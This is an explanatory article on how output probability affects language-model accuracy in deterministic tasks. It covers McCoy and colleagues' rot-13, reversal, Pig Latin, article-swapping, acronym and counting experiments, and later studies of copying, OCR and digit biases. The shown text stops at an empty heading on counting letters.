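# Why language models are more accurate when the correct answer is a probable string

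## What does it mean for a correct answer to be probable?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. People also use these programs to do sums, sort lists and decode messages. Many of these tasks have exactly one right answer. Models tend to be right more often when that answer is the kind of text that people commonly write, even though it should make no difference whether the answer is an ordinary sentence or a strange one.

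Rot-13 is a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so shifting the letters back decodes the message. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave messages in this code to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It correctly decoded "The resolution of conflicts has to be based on the truth". For "All escalation of functions had to be based on his focus", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone would write, it produced "All escalation of conflicts had to be based on his proofs". Corresponding words in the two original sentences have the same number of letters, and the decoding procedure is identical. Across all the messages tested, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the hidden sentence was ordinary and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

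### The probability of a string

During training, a model processes many passages of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the same work, give the example "I wrote a". A good model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" as the next word, and a low one to "waffle" or "the". The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to give the word that actually followed a higher probability next time. To write a reply, the software uses the model's probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This word-by-word prediction is called autoregression.

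Language models work with tokens, which are often fragments of words rather than whole words. A frequent word takes few tokens, sometimes only one, and a rare word takes more. Models use tokens because a network that had to handle every possible word and all its variations would need to be much larger, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2026), a practical guide for language researchers.

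*EMTeC* (2025), a paper on how people's eyes move over machine-written text, gives the standard notation. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the units of a text, the model computes P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the unit at position t given everything before it. The probability of a whole string is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

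Take "Stay here!" and suppose that it consists of three tokens: "Stay", "here" and the exclamation mark. Suppose too (these are invented numbers) that a model assigns "Stay" a probability of 0.002 as the start of a text, "here" a probability of 0.1 after "Stay", and the exclamation mark 0.05 after "Stay here". The string then has a probability of

0.002 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00001

or one in a hundred thousand. Now change one letter. If "hero" has a probability of only 0.0001 after "Stay", and the exclamation mark again has 0.05, then "Stay hero!" comes out at one in a hundred million, a thousand times less probable.

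The product of many small numbers is soon so small that it is hard to read, so researchers usually work with the log probability, which is the logarithm of the string's probability. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a log probability closer to zero means a more probable string. With natural logarithms, "Stay here!" has a log probability of −6.21 − 2.30 − 3.00 = −11.51, and "Stay hero!" has one of −18.42.

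Even an ordinary sentence has a very low probability, because there are so many other sentences one could write. Calling a string "probable" therefore means that it is more probable than the strings it is compared with. A fair comparison needs strings of similar length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most one, so longer strings tend to be less probable.

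Output probability means the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text, regardless of the task. This is different from the probability that a model will give that answer to a particular question. A model that had completely mastered rot-13 would give "Stay hero!" with near certainty when that was the hidden message, even though people are unlikely to write that phrase.

### Tasks with exactly one right answer

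A task is deterministic when its rule and input allow exactly one correct answer. Reversing a list of words is deterministic, and so is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. Rot-13, for example, moves each letter 13 places. Continuing "I wrote a" is not deterministic because many words would fit, and the more common ones are better guesses.

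Rot-13 moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". C is the 3rd letter, so it becomes the 16th, p. A is the 1st and becomes the 14th, n. T is the 20th, and 20 + 13 = 33 runs past the end of the alphabet, so the count starts again from a and reaches the 7th letter, g (33 − 26 = 7). Decoding moves each letter 13 places back. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places back leads to the same letter as moving 13 places forward, so encoding and decoding are the same operation.

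This procedure treats each letter separately, so it works the same way whether or not the message makes sense. "Stay hero!" takes as many steps as "Stay here!", and a few lines of code will decode both without error. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a person decoded one rot-13 message correctly, we might assume that they knew the method and could decode any other message, or use any other shift, equally well.

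### Output probability, input probability and task frequency

In a decoding problem, the answer, the input and the task can each be common or rare. Input probability is the probability of the text the model receives. Task frequency, which McCoy and colleagues also call task probability, is how often the task, or the particular variant of it, appears in training text. Rot-13 makes it possible to separate these three factors, though some are easier to separate than others.

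Output probability is the easiest to vary, because enciphered English looks like gibberish whatever the message. McCoy and colleagues used three sets of 100 sentences each. One of the ordinary sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some of its words gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the result gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and got these averages:

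| Hidden sentences | Log probability of the enciphered input | Log probability of the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −302.6 | −58.4 |
| Words replaced | −304.5 | −86.3 |
| Words replaced and shuffled | −306.9 | −144.5 |

The inputs differ by less than 2%, while the log probability of the outputs more than doubles in size. All three sets have the same average length, just under 20 tokens. If the logarithms are natural, a typical token in the ordinary sentences had a probability of about 1 in 19, and a typical token in the shuffled ones had a probability of about 1 in 1,500.

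Input probability is harder to vary alone, because the answer to a decoding task determines the enciphered text. Varying it requires answers that are about equally common but whose enciphered forms are not, and a few exist. "Cat" becomes "png", a familiar image file extension, while "dog" becomes "qbt", which means nothing. McCoy and colleagues mention some other coincidences, such as "irk" becoming its synonym "vex" and "nowhere" becoming "abjurer". Decoding "abjurer" turns a rare word into a common one, and decoding "nowhere" does the reverse.

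Such accidents could not support a large experiment, so McCoy and colleagues reversed the task and had models encode English into rot-13. The English is then the input, and its log probability ranges from −58.4 to −144.5, while the probability of the gibberish output stays the same. Rot-13 is its own inverse, so encoding and decoding use the same letter mapping. Of the other tasks in the study, only reversing a list of words is also its own inverse.

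We can vary task frequency by keeping the sentence the same and changing the shift. "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" starts with "Jryy, vg jnf abg" in rot-13 and with "Iqxx, uf ime zaf" in rot-12. The correct answer is the same string in both cases, and counting back 12 places is no harder than counting back 13. But rot-13 is over 100 times more common than rot-12 in internet text, because people on puzzle forums use it to post hints that others will not read by accident. McCoy and colleagues searched a large collection of web pages and found that shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining how such ciphers work, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

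This comparison does not completely separate task frequency from input probability. If people post more rot-13 than rot-12, then "Jryy" is also a somewhat more common string than "Iqxx", which makes it a slightly more probable input.

### Where the prediction came from

Someone testing whether a model can decode rot-13 would probably encipher sentences from newspapers or websites and count the correct answers. That test would miss the effect of answer probability on accuracy, because improbable sentences are rare in ordinary text. R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao, Dan Friedman, Matthew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University looked for this effect because they had reason to expect it. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2024.

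They began by asking what problem a model is trained to solve, and what habits a system would acquire by solving it. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. It has a long history in cognitive science, in the work of David Marr, Roger Shepard and John Anderson, and biologists reason in a similar way. For instance, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. That alone suggests they have a good memory for places, and they do better in tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on buried food.

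Anderson described the problem facing a mind in terms of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues take the goal to be predicting the next word, the environment to be internet text, and the limits to be those of a neural network, which learns statistically. Such a system should learn the statistics of word sequences, and those statistics should still influence its answers when someone gives it a cipher to decode. If the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, it will assign some probability to several answers, and the one that is most probable as text will have an advantage (the formal version of the argument uses Bayes' rule). McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable, even in deterministic tasks. They also predicted that models would do better on frequent tasks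 than on rare ones, and that input probability would matter less than output probability.

McCoy and colleagues argue that improbable answers are harder for a model than probable ones, not that a model cannot produce them. They set aside instruction tuning, a later phase of training meant to bring a model's behaviour into line with what people want, on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. Confirming their claim would not show that next-word prediction specifically is the cause. They acknowledge that sensitivity to the probability of word sequences would likely arise in any system that models the distribution of text, whatever its exact training objective.

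### Two readings of the same mistake

Suppose a model receives "Fgnl ureb!", which is "Stay hero!" in rot-13, and answers "Stay here!" This error has two quite different possible explanations.

The fault may lie in the task representation, which is whatever inside the model encodes the rule for turning inputs into answers. Perhaps the model has no general rule for shifting letters in rot-13. It may have memorised that "urer" stands for "here" because its training text paired them often enough, while "ureb" and "hero" hardly ever appeared together. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility through a comparison with birthdays. No rule leads from a public figure's name to a date of birth, so a model can supply the date only if it has memorised it. They conjecture that a model might treat a cipher in a similar way, word by word, even though a rule exists. They apply this conjecture to cases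 where the probability of the input, rather than the output, affects accuracy. If it also explains the gap between probable and improbable answers, then the gap is evidence about how the model represents rot-13.

Alternatively, the model may encode the shift rule correctly. It may even have the letters h, e, r and o available internally and still write "here", because "here" is much more probable after "Stay". The cause would then be an output prior, a tendency to produce some strings rather than others whatever the task requires. In that case the gap is evidence about what the model tends to write, and very little evidence about whether it can decode ciphers.

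Both accounts predict the same wrong answer, so a count of right and wrong answers alone cannot show which account is correct. The argument behind the prediction cannot show this either, because McCoy and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim that models actually compute a prior, only that models should behave like a system that does.

Both accounts can also be partly true. If a model applied the rule with complete certainty, only one candidate answer would remain, and no preference for ordinary text could change it. An output prior can therefore affect the answer only when there is some uncertainty. That uncertainty could come from a poor encoding of the rule, or arise between a good encoding and the written answer.

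## In which tasks does accuracy depend on the probability of the answer?

Decoding a cipher is an unusual task for a language model, so the accuracy gap between ordinary and improbable sentences could be specific to it. McCoy and colleagues looked for the same gap in four other tasks: putting a reversed sentence back in order, translating Pig Latin, moving articles within a sentence and forming acronyms. They also tested counting, where the probable answers are familiar numbers such as 100. Their first results are for the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a smaller OpenAI model.

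### Making the three sets of sentences

The ordinary sentences came from Global Voices, an online news service. On 16 June 2023, McCoy and colleagues downloaded its 50 most recent articles, all published within the previous two weeks, so that the sentences were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They used GPT-2 to find the least probable token in each sentence, and ranked the sentences by that token's probability, from highest to lowest. They then took the first 100 sentences that had no grammatical errors, unusual names, or mention of violence, death or sex.

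For the second set, they replaced words using RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. Working from left to right, they blanked out one token at a time, ranked RoBERTa's suggestions from most to least probable, and drew a substitute from the band between 90% and 95% of the cumulative probability. Words in this band are unlikely but usually still grammatical. Each substitute had as many letters as the token it replaced, and each finished sentence had as many tokens as the original. Some results were still ungrammatical, so the researchers generated 20 or more versions of every sentence and picked by hand the most improbable grammatical one.

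McCoy and colleagues made the third set by shuffling the words of the second, leaving the first and last words in place to preserve the capital letter and full stop. A shuffled sentence is ungrammatical and meaningless as well as improbable, so a low score on the third set could be due more to grammar than to probability. The second set guards against this, as does a test in which they changed a single word, for example turning "if they don't come" into "if they don't code". In that test, both models gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct, altered one.

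### Ciphers, reversed sentences, Pig Latin and acronyms

The prompts described the task, gave an example and asked for the answer directly, without intermediate steps. The software always chose the most probable next token. For the sentence tasks, an answer counted as correct only if the whole of it was right. McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences per condition, and 1,000 word lists per condition for the acronyms. GPT-4 scored as follows:

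| Task | Probable answers | Improbable answers | Probability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% | 38 |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% | 44 |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% | 55 |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% | 81 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% | 9 |

The probability gap is accuracy on the high-probability answers minus accuracy on the low-probability ones.

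Reversal is the simplest of these tasks, because the prompt contains every word of the answer and the model only has to write them in the opposite order. One of the shuffled inputs was "paintings. the with pleased he totally was not True," and the correct answer was "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings." GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings." It swapped "totally" and "he", which made the sentence a little closer to normal English.

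Memorised word pairs might explain the errors on the cipher but not those on reversal, which has no enciphered forms to memorise. The probability of the input cannot explain much of the gap in accuracy either, since a reversed sentence is improbable whether or not the original made sense. The average log probability of the inputs was −140.6 for the ordinary sentences and −148.4 for the shuffled ones, a far smaller difference than between the correct answers. McCoy and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. After allowing for input probability and length, they found that output probability had a clear effect in both language models.

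Pig Latin is a play language that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues used separate sentences for this task because people speak Pig Latin more than they write it, and they left out words with unclear spellings, such as "hour", which could become "ouray", "ourhay" or "houray". Some Pig Latin words also have two correct translations. For example, "identstray" could be "tridents" or "strident". Choosing the more common word would be a sensible guess, so they accepted any valid translation. GPT-4's errors did not come from this ambiguity. When translating the Pig Latin for "yet with rust, there may even be another reform", it wrote "trust" instead of "rust", although the prompt's "ustray" has only one t.

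Scoring whole sentences makes these gaps look larger than they are for single words. The rot-13 sentences average almost 100 characters and 20 tokens, and one wrong letter makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors were independent across tokens, GPT-4 would reach 51% sentence accuracy by getting 97% of the tokens right, but only 13% by getting 90% of them right.

The acronym test is the most tightly controlled of the five. McCoy and colleagues took all the seven-letter, two-token words in a pronouncing dictionary, ranked them by probability with GPT-2 and divided them into five groups. They drew the answers from each group in turn but always drew the words in the prompt from the most probable group. For "Salient tribune outlast parades panache emerald dweller", GPT-4 gave the correct answer, the common word STOPPED. For "Gremlin affixed manatee empress lasagna impasse naively", the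 correct answer is the rare word GAMELIN, but GPT-4 gave GAMENIL. GAMENIL is not a word, so this error does not fit the pattern in which a more familiar word replaces the correct one.

GPT-4's nine-point gap is the smallest in the table, but with 1,000 lists in each group it is far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 had a wider gap, with accuracy falling from 39% on the most common words to 18% on the rarest. The acronym gap is not directly comparable with the others because the rarest acronym answers are still dictionary words, whereas the rarest answers in the sentence tasks are jumbles that nobody would write, which makes the sentence tasks a much harder test.

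### Why the article-swapping result is harder to interpret

The 81-point gap for article swapping is the largest in the study and the least certain. McCoy and colleagues took a sentence and moved each article ("a", "an" or "the") one place to the right, so that "for a moment" became "for moment a". They asked the model to swap every article with the word before it, which restores the sentence. One of the shuffled inputs was "Hal more he the props and the across distributed takes park in." The correct answer was "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in." GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in." It rearranged most of the sentence into something closer to English and added the word "them".

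The input and the answer contain the same words in almost the same order, so an improbable answer always comes with an improbable input, and either could make the task hard. When McCoy and colleagues put both factors into one regression, the two overlapped too much for the method to separate their effects. The variance inflation factor, which measures this overlap, was over 10, and they had set a limit of 5. When they left out input probability, answer probability had a strong effect, but this showed only that accuracy depended on how probable the example was overall.

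They then ran four versions of the task on the ordinary sentences, varying which side was garbled and which way the articles had to move:

| Instruction | Input → correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap each article with the word before it | "for moment a" → "for a moment" | 65% | 83% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | "for a moment" → "a for moment" | 1% | 5% |
| Swap each article with the word after it | "a for moment" → "for a moment" | 32% | 62% |
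| Swap each article with the word after it | "for a moment" → "for moment a" | 23% | 57% |

The two versions with the higher scores both have a grammatical answer, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that output probability is mainly responsible for the differences in score. The direction of the swap cannot be the main cause, because the same instruction produced both the best score and the worst. A grammatical input does not help, since the two versions that start from a normal sentence have the lowest scores.

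The evidence for this is uneven. For a given instruction, both models always score higher on the version with the grammatical answer. But when GPT-4 had to swap articles with the word after them, the difference was only five points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 sentences. Most of the support comes from the other instruction, where GPT-4 scored 83% when the answer was grammatical and 5% when it was not. The improbable answers there have the form "a for moment", and McCoy and colleagues note that this form seems harder to process than "for moment a", whether it is in the input or the output. Output probability probably matters in article swapping, but the 81 points do not measure its effect alone.

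### Three more models, and what the results claim

For the journal version, McCoy and colleagues added three models from other companies, all current in early 2024: Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. Testing five models on five tasks gave 25 comparisons, and output probability had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in 23 of them.

One exception was Gemini 1.0 on the cipher. It decoded no sentences correctly, so its accuracy could not be lower on improbable ones. The other was Claude 3 on acronyms, which is a real exception, at least for this model and task. The difference between common and rare words was small enough that chance would produce one at least as large more than a third of the time (p = 0.38). Llama 3 also scored close to zero on shift ciphers, so its significant result there must come from a small number of correct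 answers. McCoy and colleagues also tried two weaker models, OLMo and Llama 2, but both scored 0% on most tasks and could not show a trend. Showing the models several solved examples before the question did not remove the influence of probability.

These results support the comparative claim that improbable answers are harder. McCoy and colleagues were content to use simple prompts because these put probable and improbable answers at the same disadvantage. They mention that, in informal trials, GPT-4 reversed sentences far more reliably in its chat interface than through the programming interface used for the experiments, and a version that could write and run code did much better on their tasks.

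The claim that models are more accurate when the correct answer is probable can be tested only where a model makes some mistakes, so a model that decodes every sentence perfectly is not evidence either way. The evidence against the claim would be a model that makes many mistakes, and makes them at least as often on probable answers as on improbable ones. Later experiments on copying have found something like this.

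### Copying unusual strings

Copying is simpler than any of the tasks above, since the correct answer is the input itself. A copying test therefore cannot separate the effects of output probability and input probability, but it can still show whether improbable strings are harder to copy.

Language models sometimes copy text less accurately when it is improbable. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by McKenzie and colleagues in which models asked to repeat sentences containing a typing error often corrected it. But current models copy strings of random letters well, even though these are far less probable than a sentence with a typo. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied strings of lowercase letters almost perfectly when every letter was random. Accuracy fell when the strings contained long runs of one letter, and the models often made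 these runs too long or too short.

In the test, a computer program wrote each string letter by letter. For the repetitive strings, it had about a 1% chance at each step of drawing a letter to start a new run, so these strings were much more predictable than random ones. Under the program's rules, a random string of 1,000 letters has a log probability of −3,258, compared with about −88 for a typical repetitive string of the same length. If improbable answers were always harder, the errors should have occurred on the random strings.

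Output probability could explain part of this result. After several hundred copies of the letter a, another a is very probable and the end of the string is improbable, so a preference for probable text could make a model write too many copies. It does not explain why models also stop too early.

Guo and colleagues attribute both errors to the way models find their place in the text. To copy a string, many language models appear to take the last few tokens they have written, find the same sequence in the prompt and write whatever came next there. A few letters are enough to identify the place in a random string, but in a run of 500 a's every place looks the same. Guo and colleagues proved that, for networks with certain simple ways of marking position, lengthening a run beyond a certain point has no effect on the prediction of the next token, so a model that copies the run correctly cannot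 stop at the right moment. Small models that they trained with other standard methods, including the one that most leading models use, also failed on long runs.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. They used strings about 128 to 4,000 characters long that contained only two different symbols, and lists of 200 to 500 data points that the models had to rewrite as Python lists. Many of the strings and lists contained repeated patterns by design. All three models failed on a substantial share of them, and their accuracy on the longer ones was often well below 50%.

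One of their experiments varied repetition directly. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. Flipping more symbols made the string less predictable but easier to copy, in all three models and at every block length they tried. This is the reverse of GPT-4's result on the shuffled sentences.

Wen and colleagues blame positional encoding, the part of a model that marks each token's position. To test this, they trained models with an encoding that arranges text in rows and columns, so that each symbol of the copy lies directly below its original. After training on copying, a fairly small model with this encoding did much better than the leading models. That comparison is unfair on its own because the leading models had no such special training, but Qwen3-8B, which is larger than the small model and uses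 a standard encoding, still failed after the same training.

Models make these copying errors because they lose their place in the string, which has little to do with how probable the string is. Long repetitive strings are a special case, though, and don't show that output probability is irrelevant elsewhere. The random strings are perhaps more informative, because models copy them even though they are extremely improbable. One likely reason is that a random string doesn't closely resemble any ordinary string, whereas a sentence with a typo does, as does a sentence in which "changed" has become "chanted". Models may be most likely to get an improbable answer wrong when there is a similar answer that is much more probable.

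### Reading nonsense from images

Transcribing a printed page also has one correct answer, and improbable text greatly reduces accuracy on this task. DeepSeek-OCR, a system that reads text from images, compresses the image of a page into a small number of visual tokens, and a language model then writes out the text. Of its several modes, Tiny uses the fewest visual tokens, Small uses more, and Base uses more than Small. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the system's accuracy comes from the image and how much from predicting what the page probably says.

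They started with 112 pages of English and made images of the text. Then they altered the wording in several ways, made new images and compared the system's precision, roughly the share of the transcribed text that is correct:

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Absurd words in place of key words | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78% | 88% | 94% |
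| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| Nothing but random letters | 20% | 42% | 62% |

The errors resemble GPT-4's. When reading the altered page, the system wrote "Square" for "Squeaker" and "rebroadcast" for "rebound". It turned "ayreadl" back into "already", but wrote "expected" for "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated". In Tiny mode, the system lost about ten points when one word in ten was damaged, which is roughly what it would lose if it silently repaired every damaged word and read the rest as before.

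Absurd words lowered accuracy by eleven points in Tiny mode, four in Small and less than one in Base. The text was the same in every mode, and only the amount of visual information changed. A preference for ordinary text therefore did the most harm when the system had the least visual information, as one would expect of an output prior. McCoy and colleagues could not vary uncertainty in this way, because their models always received the enciphered letters in full.

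Accuracy fell by 36 points on random letters even in Base mode, but part of that drop may be unrelated to expectations about language. The random strings mixed capitals and lowercase, and an "O" is hard to tell from an "o" without a word around it. Random text also breaks into more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. Liang and colleagues also gave random text to PaddleOCR-v5, an older kind of system that recognises characters in a separate step. Its precision fell by only 4.9 points, to 89.5%, so the images were evidently legible.

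Other systems that go straight from image to text lost far more on random letters. HunyuanOCR lost 60 points, Nougat lost 59, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general model for images and text, lost 51. Liang and colleagues conclude that systems which predict text directly from an image depend heavily on what text usually looks like, and that systems with a separate recognition step do not. Several models support the first claim, but only PaddleOCR-v5 supports the second, because the only other system with separate steps, MinerU, mistook each page for a single block of text and read less than 10% of it.

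## Do models count more accurately to familiar numbers?

Counting allows a milder comparison than most of the tasks so far, in which the improbable answers were strings that hardly anyone would write. The answer is a single number, and even the rarer numbers below 100 are common in text. When McCoy and colleagues showed GPT-4 a row of 30 letters, it correctly answered 30. It also answered 30 when the row had 29 letters, and 30 is much more common in text than 29.

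### Lists of 1 to 100 items

The experiment used 30 lists of letters and 30 lists of words at each length from 1 to 100. Each list of letters was one letter repeated, and each list of words never used the same word twice, so there was no doubt about whether to count repeats. McCoy and colleagues measured how familiar each number is by counting how often it appears in a billion words of web text.

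Long lists are harder to count than short ones, and large numbers also tend to be rarer than small ones, so either fact could explain why accuracy falls. McCoy and colleagues compared the two explanations using rank correlation. This puts the 100 numbers in order of accuracy, then in order of frequency or size, and measures how closely the two orders are related. A value of 0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that one order fully predicts the other. Accuracy rose with frequency and fell with size, and the table leaves out the sign:

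| Model and list | Correlation with frequency | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, letters | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Frequency is the better predictor in every row, though only slightly for GPT-3.5 on letters. In regressions that included both factors, frequency had a clear effect in all four cases. Size also had an effect for letters but no significant effect for words, although the effect for GPT-4 was close to significant (p = 0.07). Size may have mattered for letters because the letter lists were long runs of a single character, which also made models lose their place in the copying experiments.

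The type of item on the list affected accuracy much less than the number of items did. McCoy and colleagues replaced letters with emojis and common words with rare ones, and accuracy barely changed in three of the four cases. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on emojis than on letters. The exception was GPT-3.5, which was much less accurate when it counted emojis instead of letters.

### Frequent numbers and their neighbours

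McCoy and colleagues also ran a test that controls for the size of the number. They found twelve numbers that are at least twice as frequent as each of the two numbers below and the two above: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. For each of these numbers n, they compared lists of n items with lists of n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2 items. They used 100 lists for each frequent number and 25 for each neighbour, so both groups had 1,200 lists and the same average length. Both models were much more accurate on the frequent numbers, for both letters and words.

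*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of counting in long passages, offers a simple way to see why a general difficulty with long lists would not produce this result.

If a count takes N steps and each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of making no mistakes is (1 − γ)^N. With a 1% chance of failure per step, accuracy would be 74.7% for 29 items, 74.0% for 30 and 73.2% for 31. Accuracy should therefore decline smoothly, with no peak at 30.

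However, a model can be right more often on lists of 30 without being better at counting to 30. Suppose a model estimates every length to within two items and then rounds to the nearest multiple of ten. It would be right on every list of 30 and wrong on every list of 28, 29, 31 or 32, although its estimates are equally good for all five lengths. GPT-4's answer of 30 for 29 letters is consistent with this. One could check how often a model is right when it answers 30, but the published scores don't show this because they group the lists by their true length.

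### Frequent numbers are also round

All twelve frequent numbers are multiples of five, so the comparison cannot separate frequency from roundness. The regressions cannot either, because they had no term for roundness. A useful further test would be to compare 35, 55, 65 and 85 with their neighbours, since these are multiples of five that did not meet the frequency threshold. If roundness explains the effect, models should be more accurate on these four numbers too.

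The two explanations overlap, since round numbers are common partly because people round. But a model could learn that estimates tend to be round without favouring round numbers everywhere. In *CBEval* (2024), a study of biases in language models, a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 and gave a disproportionate number of multiples of five. This is a habit rather than an error, because an essay has no single correct grade.

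By contrast, the paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models avoided round numbers when asked to pick a number, while base models, which have only learned to predict text, did not. When the range was 1 to 30, the tuned models avoided 10 and 20 even more strongly than 5, 15 and 25. The probability of a round number therefore depends on the question, so its overall frequency on the web is only a rough guide to how strongly a model will favour it in a counting task.

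Errors on short lists are also hard for the frequency account to explain. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. If the errors only reflected how often numbers appear in web text, the models should have favoured similar wrong answers. On lists of common words, however, the most frequent wrong answers were 12, 14 and 8 for Qwen 2.5 32B, 11, 8 and 9 for OLMo 2 32B, and 13, 14 and 15 for the larger Qwen 2.5 72B.

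Several of the models did worse on odd totals than on even ones. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven. Two smaller Qwen models had this weakness before instruction tuning, and the tuning made it worse. A bias towards 12, a familiar number, might explain why Qwen so often miscounts eleven items, but it does not explain OLMo's errors. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often whole numbers appear in a sample of 50,000 documents, a rough stand-in for OLMo's training data, and did not find the cause of its errors in those frequencies.

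Models may still fall back on certain numbers, but these seem to differ from model to model. Measurements inside these models also suggest that the correct total is often still present when the answer is wrong, so the errors may come from producing the answer rather than from counting.

### Small digits

Numbers in text are also uneven in their first digits. According to Benford's law, the first digit of a number in many real collections of figures is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that digits in a large training corpus closely follow this pattern, and tested whether models reproduce it.

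Researchers built seven sets of arithmetic problems in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. Six open models all wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, instead of the expected 10%, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. In a simpler task, a model had to find the last number in a list and double it. The model was more accurate when that number began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9.

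Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons most strongly associated with the digit 1. This corrected between about 0.2% and 5% of answers, depending on the model and task. It also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points. The bias therefore causes some errors, though probably not many. They do not claim to have shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias, because that would require controlled changes to the training.

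The frequency of small leading digits cannot explain why models count more accurately to round totals. Benford's law also applies to the first two digits together, where the probability falls steadily as the number grows, with no peaks at multiples of ten. It gives 29 a probability of 1.47% and 30 a probability of 1.42%, so if it explained the difference in accuracy, models would do very slightly better on lists of 29 than on lists of 30.

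### How far current models can count

The larger of the newer models make few mistakes when counting short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Lists this short can no longer show whether the larger models favour familiar totals, because there are few or no errors to compare.

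Every model still miscounts when lists get long enough. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many identical items 205 models could count. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact total more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to the limit, then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth as long as the capacity.

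Below the limit, the familiarity of the total makes little visible difference. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave the exact count at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated errors, so it was as accurate on unremarkable totals such as 283 as on round ones such as 300. Beyond the limit, when a model's answer was off by more than ten, it tended to be one of a few round numbers, whatever the true length. This resembles DeepSeek-OCR's errors on the least detailed images.

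Other errors have nothing to do with familiar numbers. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, which accounted for 32 of its 47 errors. Such an error would turn 437 into 337, which is not a familiar number. The same error was common when Dai and Fan asked for the total in words or as separate digits, so it does not come from the way the final number is written.

The limit also depends on what the list contains. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The correct totals are the same numbers with either separator, so their frequency cannot explain the difference.

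Counting is even harder when the model must first find the items in a passage. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, median accuracy in short passages, without written reasoning, fell from 100% for 3 items to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20, even though 10 and 20 are round and very common numbers. Writing out reasoning first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, although large totals in long passages remained difficult. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model reliably counted occurrences of one word in a paragraph, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in a long one.

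### Counting letters in a word

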